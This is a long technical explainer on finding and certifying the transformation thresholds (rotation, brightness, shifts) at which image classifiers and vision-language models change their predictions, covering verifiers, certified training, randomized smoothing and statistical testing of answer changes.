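The four-pixel classifier shows why a single bisection isn't enough. Suppose the attacker starts with a chequered picture whose pixels are 0, 1, 0 and 1, which has a margin of −4. Bisecting between the original and this picture finds the boundary at a blend that is about 18% chequered picture, where the largest pixel change is 0.165. By testing random changes around that blend, the attacker then learns that lowering the first and third pixels and raising the others helps to flip the label. If the attacker changes all four pixels of the original by the same amount in those directions and bisects on that amount, the result is 0.1, the true minimum.

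Bisection can miss the first flip, as it did with the photograph whose prediction recovered after 8 degrees. This matters little to an attacker, because any nearby flip will do and each new round approaches the original image along a different line, so a later round can make up for a flip that an earlier one missed. But a tester who wants the flip threshold for rotation needs the first flip on a single curve, and repeating the bisection between the same two angles would give the same answer.

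## Proving that no smaller transformation changes the prediction

A search can find that a 7.0-degree rotation flips the prediction, but it can't rule out a flip at a smaller angle it didn't test. Ruling that out takes a mathematical proof about the network, unless the software rotates images by copying whole pixels. Copying produces only finitely many distinct images, so a tester can run the network on all of them, as VeriVis does.

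Suppose a proof shows that no rotation from 0 to 4.2 degrees in one direction changes the prediction, which makes that interval a certified range, and a search finds a flip at 7.0 degrees. The flip threshold in that direction then lies between 4.2 and 7.0 degrees. A better search may lower the upper bound and a better proof may raise the lower one, but neither bound can cross the true threshold. If the first flip is at 7.0 degrees, the whole gap of 2.8 degrees comes from the weakness of the proof method.

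### Why bisection works on whole ranges

Bisection can miss the first flip if each step tests only a single angle, because the prediction may recover at larger angles. Testing whether the whole range from 0 to φ is free of flips avoids this problem. If 0 to 10 degrees is free of flips, then so is 0 to 5. The test therefore passes for every φ below the threshold and fails for every φ above it.

Take the earlier photograph whose prediction flips between 7 and 8 degrees and again above 21. A verifier is a program that tries to prove statements about a network. With a perfect verifier, the bisection goes like this:

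| Query | Range | Free of flips? | Threshold lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 15 | no | 0 and 15 |
| 2 | 0 to 7.5 | no | 0 and 7.5 |
| 3 | 0 to 3.75 | yes | 3.75 and 7.5 |
| 4 | 0 to 5.625 | yes | 5.625 and 7.5 |
| 5 | 0 to 6.5625 | yes | 6.5625 and 7.5 |

The search closes in on 7 degrees, whereas bisection on single angles ended at 21.

Many real verifiers return only "proved" or "unknown", and "unknown" can mean either that the range contains a flip or that the verifier's calculations were too rough to rule one out. A tester can treat "unknown" as "no" and still get a valid certified range, because the "proved" results still hold. But the tester needs a flip on an actual rotated photograph to set an upper limit on the threshold, since an "unknown" doesn't show that a flip exists.

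A verifier with a time limit might also return "unknown" for 0 to 5 degrees but succeed on 0 to 6, if it divides the second range more favourably. The second proof covers the first range too, but a bisection that got "unknown" at 5 would never try 6. It is often simpler to prove 0 to 0.5 degrees, then 0.5 to 1, and so on until a piece fails, which also avoids proving the same angles twice.

### How interval methods work

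The simplest verifiers replace every number in the calculation with an interval that is sure to contain it:

1. Choose a small range of angles.
2. For each pixel of the rotated image, calculate a lowest and a highest possible value over that range.
3. Pass these bounds through the network, calculating the lowest and highest possible output of every neuron.
4. Compare the lowest possible score of the reference class with the highest possible score of every other class. If the reference class is still ahead, no angle in the range can flip the prediction.
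5. If it isn't, split the range and try again with the smaller pieces.

We can work through one pixel by hand. Take an output pixel 50 columns to the right of the centre and angles from 0 to 0.5 degrees. The point it comes from moves by r = 50 × sin φ rows, or between 0 and 0.436 rows. (It also moves sideways by less than 0.002 columns, which we can ignore.) Suppose the original pixel there has a value of 100 and its neighbour in the next row has a value of 200. Bilinear interpolation gives

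value = (1 − r) × 100 + r × 200

which rises from 100 to 143.6 over the range.

Interval arithmetic bounds the two terms separately. The first lies between 56.4 and 100, and the second between 0 and 87.3, so the sum lies between 56.4 and 187.3. These bounds are correct but three times as wide as the true range. They allow both weights to reach their maximums at the same time, which can't happen because the weights add to 1.

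Splitting the range into five pieces of 0.1 degrees tightens the bounds on the pixel's value, to between 91.3 and 117.5 for the first piece and between 126.2 and 152.4 for the last. Suppose the prediction's margin is 170 minus this value. Over the whole range, the lowest margin the bounds allow is 170 − 187.3 = −17.3, so the result is "unknown". With five pieces, it is 170 − 152.4 = 17.6, which proves that no transformation in the range flips the prediction.

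Each neuron's range is calculated in the same way. If a neuron computes 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.5 and b between 0.3 and 0.6, its output lies between 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7. This again treats a and b as independent, although both may depend on the same edge in the picture and rise together, so the calculated range can be too wide. The excess width builds up from layer to layer, so deeper networks generally need narrower pieces. In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) used pieces of 0.25 degrees for a small network on MNIST digits, which meant 240 pieces to cover rotations of up to 30 degrees either way. For larger networks they used pieces of 0.001 degrees, so even 5 degrees either way took 10,000 pieces.

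### Keeping the pixels tied to the angle

The bounds are tighter if the verifier accounts for the fact that all the pixels depend on one number. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) does this with Semantify-NN, a tool that adds the transformation to the front of the network as extra layers. The combined network takes the amount of change as input instead of thousands of separate pixels, and existing verifiers for pixel changes can handle it.

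They tested the idea on changes of lightness, measured from 0 to 1, using a six-layer CIFAR-10 network. When they bounded each pixel separately and bisected on the size of the change, they could certify an average range of only 0.00043. The extra layers raised this to 0.047, and splitting the range raised it to 0.244. A grid search found flips at 0.263 on average, so the certified range could not have been much larger.

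Rotation is harder because a given source pixel affects a given output pixel only over a narrow range of angles. Mohapatra and colleagues also prove that if this type of verifier certifies a set of images in one pass, it also certifies every blend of them. Blending a "1" tilted 30 degrees to the left with one tilted 30 degrees to the right produces a faint X, which a network need not label "1". The verifier can therefore fail on a wide range of angles even when every rotated digit keeps its label.

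Splitting the rotation range finely enough would have taken about 40,000 separate proofs per image. Semantify-NN reduces the cost by calculating neuron bounds for 100 small pieces at a time, merging them, and doing the most expensive part of the proof once for all 100. The results below are averages over 200 images:

| Network | Certified up to | Flip found at |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two layers of 1,024 neurons | 46.2 degrees | 51.4 degrees |
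| MNIST, convolutional | 43.3 degrees | 48.0 degrees |
| German traffic signs, four layers of 256 | 31.5 degrees | 33.4 degrees |
| CIFAR-10, five layers of 2,048 | 14.8 degrees | 37.5 degrees |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 10.7 degrees | 30.8 degrees |

The gap is narrow for traffic signs but more than 20 degrees wide for CIFAR-10, where the true average could be anywhere within it. Each result also covers only flips to one randomly chosen class. A smaller transformation could flip the prediction to some other class, so these figures may overstate the smallest transformation that changes the prediction at all.

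### Sloping bounds and bent ones

DeepG, which Mislav Balunović and colleagues published in 2019, bounds each pixel with two straight lines that depend on the angle. Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, describe the method and extend it. To find a lower line for one pixel:

1. Calculate the pixel's value at a sample of angles.
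2. Fit a line that stays below all the sampled values but as close to them as possible.
3. Calculate the most by which the line could rise above the pixel's value at any angle, including those not in the sample.
4. Lower the line by that amount.

The third step requires a limit on how fast the pixel's value can change with the angle. This limit is much easier to find than the one for a network's margin because it depends only on the rotation formula and the neighbouring pixel values. In the worked example, the value rises almost in a straight line from 100 to 143.6, so the upper and lower lines would nearly coincide.

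Over a larger angle, a pixel may brighten as an edge passes and then darken again, so straight lines fit its brightness badly. Batten and colleagues use bent lines with two straight segments. They tested 50 MNIST digits with a limit of 30 minutes each. On a convolutional network with rotations of up to 10 degrees, the share of digits certified rose from 20% with straight lines to 48% with bent ones. The method found no counterexamples, so the other 52% remained undecided.

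The improvement is smaller when the verifier splits the range first. For a combination of rotation and shearing on CIFAR-10, DeepG certified 54.2% of images. With a more precise network verifier, the share rose to 65.0% using straight lines and 66.0% using bent lines, so nearly all of the gain came from the verifier.

The same experiments show why the upper end of a bracket needs a real transformed image. On a two-layer network with shearing, the verifier using straight lines certified 20% of digits and reported counterexamples for the other 80%. With bent lines, it certified 26%. If both runs used the same 50 digits, at least three of the straight-line run's counterexamples must have been images that satisfied the loose bounds but that no amount of shearing would produce.

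### Training a network to be easier to verify

Yang and colleagues instead trained networks whose bounds stay tight. For each training image, their method picks a random angle and calculates the usual training loss at that angle. It then bounds the class scores over a small range around the angle and calculates a second loss for the worst case. In that case, the correct class gets its lowest possible score and every other class gets its highest. Training reduces a weighted sum of the two losses.

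This requires bounds at every training step, which older verifiers were far too slow to supply. Yang and colleagues noticed that the interpolation weights depend on the angle range and the size of the image but not on its content. Their verifier calculates the weights once and uses them for a whole batch of images on a graphics card. They compared it with DeepG, which they ran on networks trained on deliberately harmful images:

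| Test | Method | Accuracy | Certified | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, up to 30 degrees | DeepG | 99.1% | 86.0% | 19 s |
| MNIST, up to 30 degrees | Certified training | 99.1% | 94.2% | 0.0005 s |
| CIFAR-10, up to 10 degrees | DeepG | 71.2% | 65.0% | 78 s |
| CIFAR-10, up to 10 degrees | Certified training | 80.5% | 63.2% | 0.47 s |

The certified column gives the share of images that the network provably labels correctly at every angle in the range. DeepG's shares come from only 100 images, and the others from 10,000, because DeepG was so slow. On the same 100 CIFAR-10 images, certified training also reached 65%.

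The method also worked on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, but the results were modest. A WideResNet labelled 32.2% of the images correctly, and for 17.4% of the images the label was certified to stay correct under rotations of up to 5 degrees. Certified training made a much bigger difference in a driving task. For camera tilts of up to 2 degrees, the bounds on the predicted steering angle were 5.4 degrees wide on average. For an ordinarily trained network, they were 180 degrees wide, which covers every possible steering angle and so proves nothing about the prediction.

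### GeoRobust and its assumptions

All these verifiers need the network's weights. GeoRobust, a tool from 2023, needs only its outputs. Wang, Xu and colleagues, in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, based it on DIRECT, a 1993 method for finding the lowest point of a function. With one parameter, GeoRobust works like this:

1. Measure the margin at the centre of the range.
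2. Divide the range into three equal parts and measure the margin at the centres of the two new ones.
3. Choose which parts to divide next, favouring those with a low margin and those that are still large.
4. Repeat until the query limit or the smallest permitted part is reached.
5. Use the steepest slope measured so far to estimate how much lower the margin might be near the lowest point found.

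For the photograph with flips between 7 and 8 degrees, a search from −30 to 30 degrees first tests 0, then −20 and 20. Dividing the part nearest the first flip each time adds tests at 6.67 degrees, then 4.44 and 8.89, then 5.93 and 7.41. The prediction flips at 7.41 degrees, which a search that stopped one division earlier would have missed.

Wang and colleagues prove that GeoRobust gets as close as desired to the lowest margin, given enough queries. The proof assumes that the margin can't change by more than some fixed amount per degree. They show that this holds for bilinear image transformations and rely on other research for the networks. But the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of parameters and depends on that fixed amount, which is unknown, so a tester can't tell when the search has run long enough.

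The estimate in the last step relies on sampled slopes, which can miss a narrow dip in the margin, and it covers only the area near the lowest point found so far. A "verified" label from GeoRobust is therefore strong evidence that no flip exists, but not a proof.

In return, GeoRobust can test much larger networks. Wang and colleagues ran it on 18 ImageNet classifiers with combinations of rotation up to 20 degrees, 10% scaling and shifts of about 22 pixels. The large version of BEiT, an image transformer, labelled 85.6% of the untransformed images correctly. It still labelled 65.6% correctly under the worst transformations found, and GeoRobust "verified" 58.2%. For ResNet50, the figures were 78.4%, 54.0% and 31.1%. The gap between the last two figures is the share of images for which the search found no error but even GeoRobust's own estimate couldn't rule one out.

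### Guarantees for a smoothed classifier

Another way to handle large networks is to change the classifier. Randomized smoothing makes many random variations of an image, runs the original network on each and outputs the most frequent label. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) adapted this technique to image transformations in *TSS* (transformation-specific smoothing).

Brightness is a simple case. The smoothed classifier adds a random amount of brightness to each copy, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability of the most frequent label and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Leaving clipping aside, the label of the smoothed classifier can't change for any brightness shift smaller than

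(σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If σ is 30 levels and the network outputs "dog" for 90% of the copies and "fox" for 10%, the limit is 15 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 38 levels.

The formula works because brightening the photograph by 20 levels moves the whole distribution of random copies by the same amount. The old and new distributions overlap heavily, which limits how far the share of copies labelled "dog" can fall. In the worst case, it falls to 73% after 20 levels and to 50% after 38.

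Rotation doesn't fit this argument, because interpolation makes two turns of 15 degrees different from one turn of 30. For rotation, Li and colleagues smooth with random pixel noise instead:

1. Rotate the image to a series of closely spaced angles.
2. At each angle, run the network on up to 10,000 noisy copies and calculate how large a pixel change the smoothed label can withstand.
3. Prove that the image at every angle in between differs from the nearest tested one by less than that.

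The third step uses only the images, not the network, so a computer can sample them much more finely and calculate a reliable limit on how fast they change. This limit covers the angles between the tested ones, where GeoRobust can only make estimates.

On ImageNet, Li and colleagues certified that their smoothed classifier labels 30.4% of images correctly at every rotation up to 30 degrees in either direction. It labeled 37.8% correctly under their attacks, so the true share lies between those figures. On CIFAR-10, they certified 63.6% over the same range, compared with 10.6% for DeepG.

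These guarantees can be wrong because they rely on probabilities estimated from random samples. Li and colleagues set the error level at 0.1%. The guarantees also cover only the smoothed classifier, so they put no lower limit on the angle that flips the original network's prediction. A user who wants the guarantee has to deploy the smoothed version and run the network many times for every photograph.

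Smoothing makes it possible to prove robustness, but it doesn't always make a classifier more robust in practice. When ImageNet images were rescaled by up to 30%, an ordinary network kept 49.8% accuracy under attack, while the smoothed network kept 36.4% and had a certified accuracy of 26.4%.

### The chance of a flip at a random angle

CC-Cert, the method of Pautov and colleagues, keeps the original network but proves only a bound on the probability that a randomly drawn angle flips the prediction. Suppose a photograph's prediction flips only at angles between 7 and 8 degrees, and all angles from −10 to 10 degrees are equally likely. The chance of a flip is then 5%, so a tester who accepts a 10% risk would count the photograph as robust, whereas a certified range would have to stop at 7 degrees.

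The method builds on the fact that a label can't change unless some class score moves by at least half the original gap between the top two, written d. Let Z be the largest change in any score after a random rotation. For any positive number t,

P(Z ≥ d) ≤ (average of e^(tZ)) / e^(td)

This is a Chernoff bound, a standard upper limit on the probability of large values. If d is 0.25, t is 20 and the average of e^(20Z) is 3, the probability of a flip is at most 3 / e⁵, or about 2%.

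The true average is unknown, so CC-Cert estimates it from 200 random rotations. It repeats this 30 times, keeps the largest bound, and divides it by 0.9 for safety. Pautov and colleagues prove that this bound is very unlikely to be too low if e^(tZ) has a spread roughly equal to its average and is skewed towards high values. If a few rare angles cause enormous changes in the scores, the spread may be much larger and the samples may miss those angles.

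CC-Cert suits a hand-held camera whose tilts follow a known distribution. It offers less protection against someone who can choose the angle, because a range of angles that changes the prediction can be rare under that distribution and still easy to find. It is also slow, taking between one and 33 minutes on CIFAR-10.

### An exact answer inside a vision-language model

In *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026) derived an exact formula for every flip caused by one kind of change in models that compare images with text, such as CLIP. CLIP converts a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that we can treat as an arrow of length 1. It converts a caption for each class into another such arrow, then predicts the class whose arrow is closest in direction to the picture's.

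Yang and colleagues describe a change with two captions, such as "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza". The arrows for these captions define a flat plane. The method splits the picture's arrow into a part inside the plane and a part at right angles to it, then turns only the first part, from the plain caption towards the triangular one. If φ is the direction of that part within the plane, the difference between the scores of two classes is

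margin(φ) = A cos φ + B sin φ + C

A and B depend on how the two class vectors differ within the plane, and C depends on how they differ outside it. The prediction can flip only where this expression is zero for some pair of classes.

With A = 0.3, B = −0.4 and C = 0.1, the margin is 0.4 at φ = 0. The cosine and sine terms combine into a single wave:

0.5 × cos(φ + 53.1°) + 0.1 = 0

so cos(φ + 53.1°) = −0.2, and the first positive solution is φ ≈ 48.4 degrees. The picture's own starting direction needn't be 0. If it is 10 degrees, the arrow turns by another 38.4 before the flip.

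The scores of two classes cross at most twice per full turn, unless they are equal at every angle. For 1,000 classes, the tester therefore needs to check at most 1,998 angles to find where another class first overtakes the reference class. The reference class can gain or lose the highest score only at these angles, so the method also finds the exact angle of every later recovery.

This angle is measured in the model's internal space, so 48.4 degrees doesn't correspond to rotating the photograph by 48.4 degrees. Rotating a photograph moves its embedding along a complicated curve that the formula doesn't describe. In one of the paper's examples, the label of a gyoza picture changes to "samosa" 77% of the way towards "triangular", but never changes on the way towards "on a plate".

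The formula is exact for the path of the arrow, but a photograph of a real triangular gyoza might have an embedding some distance from that path. Yang and colleagues allow for this by requiring a minimum margin. If the real embedding may be up to δ away, the margin must exceed δ times the distance between the two class arrows. Suppose δ is 0.1 and the class arrows are 1 apart. The margin in the example must then stay above 0.1, so the guarantee holds only up to 36.9 degrees instead of 48.4.

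They didn't measure how large δ is for real pictures, but they compared their paths with sequences of photographs by calculating what share of each kept its original label. For aircraft from different viewpoints, the two shares differed by 26.8 percentage points on average when captions defined the change. For dishes in different shapes, the difference was zero, though they caution that this can happen simply because the label never flips in the reference sequence.

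### The largest networks verified so far

The size of the largest verified network depends on how strict the guarantee has to be. Among the methods described here, the largest network with a proof that covers every value in a range, with no statistical error, is the six-layer CIFAR-10 network that Mohapatra and colleagues certified for changes of lightness. It has 2,048 neurons per layer and at least 23 million weights, but its input images are only 32 × 32 pixels and each proof rules out flips to just one other class. The two networks that Yang and colleagues trained on Tiny ImageNet in 2022 take larger images (56 × 56 pixels) but have fewer weights, roughly 8 and 13 million judging by their listed layers. TSS certified a ResNet50, which has about 26 million weights, on full ImageNet photographs, but its guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier and allows a small chance of error. GeoRobust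 handled a vision transformer with 300 million weights, but without a formal proof. The embedding formula can be applied to a CLIP model of any size because it doesn't track pixels through the network.

Transformers, the design behind most current vision-language models, are particularly hard to verify. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes the field as still at a very early stage. A transformer repeatedly multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, so a verifier has to bound their product knowing only the range of each. If one lies between 1 and 2 and the other between −1 and 1, the product can be anywhere from −2 to 2, and its graph is a saddle that a flat surface fits badly. Liu, Zhang and Zhao combine two flat bounds to fit the saddle more closely. They tested the method on small text classifiers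 and TinyBERT, a compact language model, by changing the numbers that represent words.

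## Changed answers in vision-language models

Some vision-language models, such as CLIP, only score an image against a list of captions. A tester can measure their flips the same way as a classifier's, and a formula gives the exact boundary for some changes inside the model. Other models answer in words. If asked what animal is in the dog photograph, such a model might write "a dog" for the upright picture, "it looks like a small dog" when it is rotated 5 degrees, and "a fox" at 14 degrees.

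A flip occurs when the label for the transformed image differs from the label for the original. This definition assumes that a program can tell whether two labels are the same, that the model always gives the same output for the same image, and that the transformation doesn't change the right output. Each of these assumptions can fail when the output is text.

### When two answers mean the same thing

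A letter-by-letter comparison would count a change from "a dog" to "it looks like a small dog" as a flip. The simplest remedy is to restrict the answers. *BRUCE* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions and compares only the option letters. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) uses questions with short answers, such as "yes" or "no", and ignores differences in capitals, spaces and full stops. But restricting the answers forces a model to choose between a dog and a fox even when it has become unsure which it sees.

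Longer answers have to be compared by meaning. In *Geometric Parrots*, Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026) score responses in two stages. A program with fixed rules first compares each response with the correct answer. A second checker looks only at the responses the program rejected, and accepts those that state the right answer in other words. The researchers audited the second checker's decisions by hand. A flip test could use the same order, checking meaning only when two answers differ as text, so that the meaning check could remove false flips but not add any.

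Some pairs of answers neither match nor contradict each other. If the model writes "an animal" at 10 degrees and "a fox" at 14, the flip threshold is 10 degrees for a tester who counts lost detail as a change and 14 for one who doesn't. The rule for counting a change can greatly affect the results. Yousaf and colleagues, in their underwater tests, counted a violation whenever one of CLIP's confidence scores moved by more than a cutoff. With a single randomly chosen transformation, the violation rate fell from 42.9% at a 1% cutoff to 1.8% at a 3% cutoff and zero at a 5% cutoff.

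### The same image, asked twice

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token and usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. At a "temperature" of zero, it always uses the most probable token, which should make the output repeatable.

Hosted models can give different scores to identical requests, even at temperature zero. In *You Cannot Photograph the Same Street Twice*, Tan (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate street photographs from 0 to 10 on 12 qualities, such as greenery and safety, at that setting. Scores for identical requests differed by 0.01 points on average in one batch and by 0.24 in a later one. Between the two batches, scores for the same request differed by 0.58 points. A tester therefore needs to measure the variation between identical requests in the same batch as the transformed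 images.

Saving an image again can also change the scores. When Tan saved photographs at a JPEG quality of 88 instead of 92, a difference nobody can see, the scores moved by 0.52 points. Photographing the same unchanged street on a later visit moved them by 0.80. Since rotated images usually go through an extra save, the untransformed images should go through it too. Otherwise, researchers may mistake the effect of compression for an effect of rotation.

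A yes-or-no test by Tan had far fewer errors on its control pairs. Tan rendered each of 40 street panoramas with a narrow and a wide simulated camera, then asked Gemini whether the street had physically changed between the two pictures. Gemini answered yes for 23 of the 40 pairs. It answered yes for 2 when the fields of view were almost the same, and for none when the two pictures were identical.

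Small differences can grow when a model reasons at length, because each token depends on those before it. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (Jung, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-VL-8B examined a robot scene at two slightly different exposures. The two outputs were identical until one continued with "a new task" and the other with "another task", and they ended in different answers. Outputs mostly diverge where two tokens are nearly tied. The gap between the top two probabilities was below 0.3 at 93.0% of the points where the outputs diverged, but at only 11.7% of the others. However, the gap in the original run barely predicted which answers would flip, so it is a poor substitute for a classifier's margin.

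The background rate can also depend on whether the first answer was right. Jawaid and colleagues tested whether models abandon their answers under pressure. As a control, they only asked for a final answer again. Their figures imply that in this control, Gemini 3.8 Flash changed about 2% of its right answers to wrong ones and 22% of its wrong answers to right ones. For Claude Opus 5, the rates were about 2% and 17%. The model's earlier answer was still in the conversation, so these weren't independent repeats, but they suggest that a single background rate for a whole test set could be far too low for some images and too high for others.

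### Questions whose answer should change

Rotating a picture can change the correct answer to "What is on the left?" but not the colour of a suit. Rosenfeld and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to separate questions that depend on orientation from those that don't, then rotated the pictures through a full circle in steps of 30 degrees. Answers to the orientation questions changed much more often, as they should, but a considerable number of the other answers changed too.

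Rotating an image can change the correct answer to a question about orientation, so a model that keeps its original answer may be wrong. If a turtle faces left, the answer to "Is the turtle facing left?" should be "yes" after a 5-degree rotation and "no" after a 180-degree rotation. A tester can list the correct answer for each range of angles and check the model's answers against the list, leaving out angles at which the turtle faces diagonally, but it is usually easier to drop orientation questions from the test.

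### A threshold above the background rate

A workable definition for answers in words replaces the single comparison with rates:

1. Ask the question about the untransformed image many times. The most common answer is the reference answer.
2. Ask again, with fresh runs, and record the share of answers that differ in meaning from the reference answer. This is the background rate, b.
3. Do the same at each parameter value φ to get the rate of changed answers, p(φ).
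4. The flip threshold is the smallest size of φ at which p(φ) is at least b + Δ, where Δ is an amount chosen in advance.

Suppose 5% of the answers about the upright dog photograph differ from "a dog", and Δ is 10 percentage points. If the rate is 9% at 8 degrees and first reaches 15% at 10 degrees, the flip threshold is 10 degrees. For a model that always gives the same answer to the same input, b is zero and p(φ) is either 0 or 1, so this definition agrees with the original one.

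Estimating these rates takes many runs. To tell a rate p₁ from a rate p₂, with a significance level of 5% and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of trials needed at each level is about

n = (1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p̄ is the average of the two rates. For 5% and 15%, this is (0.832 + 0.351)² / 0.01, or about 140. The number depends strongly on the gap:

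| Background rate | Rate on the transformed image | Trials per level |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 435 |
| 5% | 15% | 140 |
| 5% | 25% | 49 |
| 5% | 55% | 12 |

Testing one photograph at every whole degree from 1 to 30, in one direction, would take 30 × 140 queries plus 140 for the background, or 4,340 in total. Every angle uses the same background rate, b, so the tester can save some queries by measuring it very precisely. If b is known almost exactly, about 53 trials per angle are enough.

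Testing many angles also creates false alarms. Even if rotation has no effect, each test has a 2.5% chance of wrongly showing an increase. With 30 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 53%, and the first would become the reported threshold. The chance is somewhat lower when the tests share one background measurement, because they are then less independent. Repeating the trials at the first angle that shows an increase, with fresh background runs, catches nearly all of these false alarms.

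The trials can also come from different photographs, with one query for each photograph at each angle. This takes far fewer queries, but it gives a boundary for the whole test set rather than a threshold for each image.

### Searching when the answers are partly random

Plain bisection queries the model once per step, so a single misleading answer can permanently send the search into the wrong half of the range. Suppose the answer changes in 5% of runs below 10 degrees and in 90% of runs above. A bisection from 0 to 30 degrees queries 15, 7.5, 11.25, 9.4 and 10.3 degrees. The probability that all five queries send the search in the right direction is 0.9³ × 0.95², or 66%, so about one search in three ends in the wrong place even though the boundary is sharp. If the rate above 10 degrees is only 15%, the first query sends the search in the wrong direction 85% of the time.

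Repeating each query helps when the boundary is sharp. Taking the majority of five answers at each step raises the chance of a correct search from 66% to 97%, using 25 queries. A majority vote can't distinguish a 5% rate of changed answers from a 15% rate, because most answers are unchanged on both sides of the boundary. In that case, each step needs about 140 runs and a comparison with the background rate.

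Another approach keeps a probability for every possible threshold instead of discarding half the range. In the sharp example, if both halves were equally likely at first, an unchanged answer at 15 degrees makes it 90.5% likely that the threshold is above 15. The next query is at the angle that splits the updated probability in half, about 21.7 degrees. If the following answers are all changed, the probability shifts back to thresholds below 15 degrees and the search recovers from the early error.

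A fitted curve uses the answers from all angles together. With a curve like the psychometric ones fitted to people's answers,

p(φ) = b + (c − b) / (1 + e^(−k(φ − m)))

where c is the rate at large angles, k is the steepness and m is the midpoint. The threshold is the angle at which p(φ) = b + Δ:

φ* = m − ln((c − b)/Δ − 1) / k

If b is 0.05, c is 0.65, k is 0.4, m is 14 and Δ is 0.10, the threshold is 14 − ln(5)/0.4, or about 10 degrees. Twenty runs at each of the 16 even angles from 0 to 30 degrees take only 320 queries.

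All of these shortcuts assume that the rate of changed answers rises with the angle. If answers change back at larger angles, as classifiers' predictions sometimes do, a sweep with repeated runs is safer.

### Shifts of a few pixels

Rosenfeld and colleagues applied 27 fixed changes to each picture, including eight sideways shifts of 4 to 16 pixels, rotations of 30 degrees in both directions and a reduction to 90% of the original size. The shifts were circular, so pixels pushed off one side reappeared on the other. For each type of change, the table shows the share of pictures from NaturalBench, a set of simple questions about photographs, for which at least one change of that type altered the answer.

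| Model | Eight shifts | Two rotations | One reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17% | 17% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 24% | 30% | 9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 11% | 14% | 2% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 14% | 27% | 2% |
| InternVL | 14% | 21% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 15% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17% | 16% | 6% |

The last two rows cover only 560 pictures. On other test sets, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was more sensitive to rotation when the questions involved reading. A 30-degree turn in at least one direction changed 26% of its answers about documents, compared with 14% on a general set.

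These columns aren't comparable, because eight attempts are more likely to change an answer than one. A single shift changed GPT-4o's answer 8% of the time on average. If every picture had the same independent 8% chance at each shift, eight shifts would have changed the answer at least once for 49% of the pictures. The actual figure was 19%, so the changes were concentrated in a minority of fragile pictures.

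The missing background rate matters most for the two hosted models. If repeating the same question about an unshifted picture changed 2% of answers at random, eight repeats would change at least one answer for 15% of the pictures. Rosenfeld and colleagues turned random sampling off, but Tan's results show that doing so doesn't guarantee identical outputs from a hosted model.

One of their examples also casts doubt on any search that assumes the answer flips only once. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "yes" when asked whether a picture contained two monarch butterflies, then "no" after the picture was shifted by two pixels. The answer changed repeatedly over other small shifts, and the probability of "yes" varied widely rather than staying near one half.

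Stable answers were more often correct. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 79% of all questions correctly, but 88% of those for which none of the visual changes altered its answer. An operator who doesn't know the right answers could therefore treat an answer that changes under a small shift as a warning that it may be wrong.

### How the pictures behind a flip rate were chosen

Jung and colleagues tested newer models on physics questions that need several steps of reasoning. They lightened or darkened each picture by about half a photographic stop (roughly 40% more light or 30% less). They made 15 random versions of each picture and apparently counted the picture as flipped if any version changed the answer.

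| Model | Accuracy on originals | Pictures flipped | Lowest possible average per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 9.6% | 0.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.8% | 21.7% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.3% | 47.6% | 4.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 47.8% | 62.4% | 6.3% |

The last column is calculated from the third and gives the average flip rate per version if all pictures were equally fragile. The true average is higher if the flips cluster in some pictures. If Claude Opus 4.8 randomly changed its answer in 1.6% of repeats with no change to the picture, spread evenly over the pictures, that would account for the whole 21.7%. The two smaller models ran locally with all randomness removed, and when Jung and colleagues repeated one full experiment, all 1,040 outputs were identical. The smaller models' flips must therefore come from the change in exposure. Jung and colleagues don't report the same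 check for GPT-5.5 and Claude.

Of the 41 pictures that changed GPT-5.5's answer, 31 also changed Qwen3-VL-8B's. Some of this overlap is hard to explain by chance alone. Random variation between repeated runs could still contribute, since both models may answer a hard question inconsistently.

Jung and colleagues searched for rotations of 1.5 to 4 degrees that changed a model's answer about a medical image. They found one for 57.3% of the pictures in the Qwen3-VL-8B test pool and 63.0% in the Gemma-3-12B pool. For each picture, the search tried random angles until it had found both a rotation that changed the answer and one that didn't, and it gave up after 15 attempts without a change. They had also removed questions that a model could answer without the picture. The percentages are therefore the share of selected pictures for which a search succeeded, which is higher than the chance that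 one small rotation changes an answer.

They built the pools to test a repair method called FlipDir, which learns the directions in which flips move a model's internal values and dampens those directions whenever the top two tokens are nearly tied. On the rotated medical images, it restored 56.4% of Qwen3-VL-8B's flipped answers, but it also changed about a fifth of the answers that had been stable.

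### More distortion doesn't always do more harm

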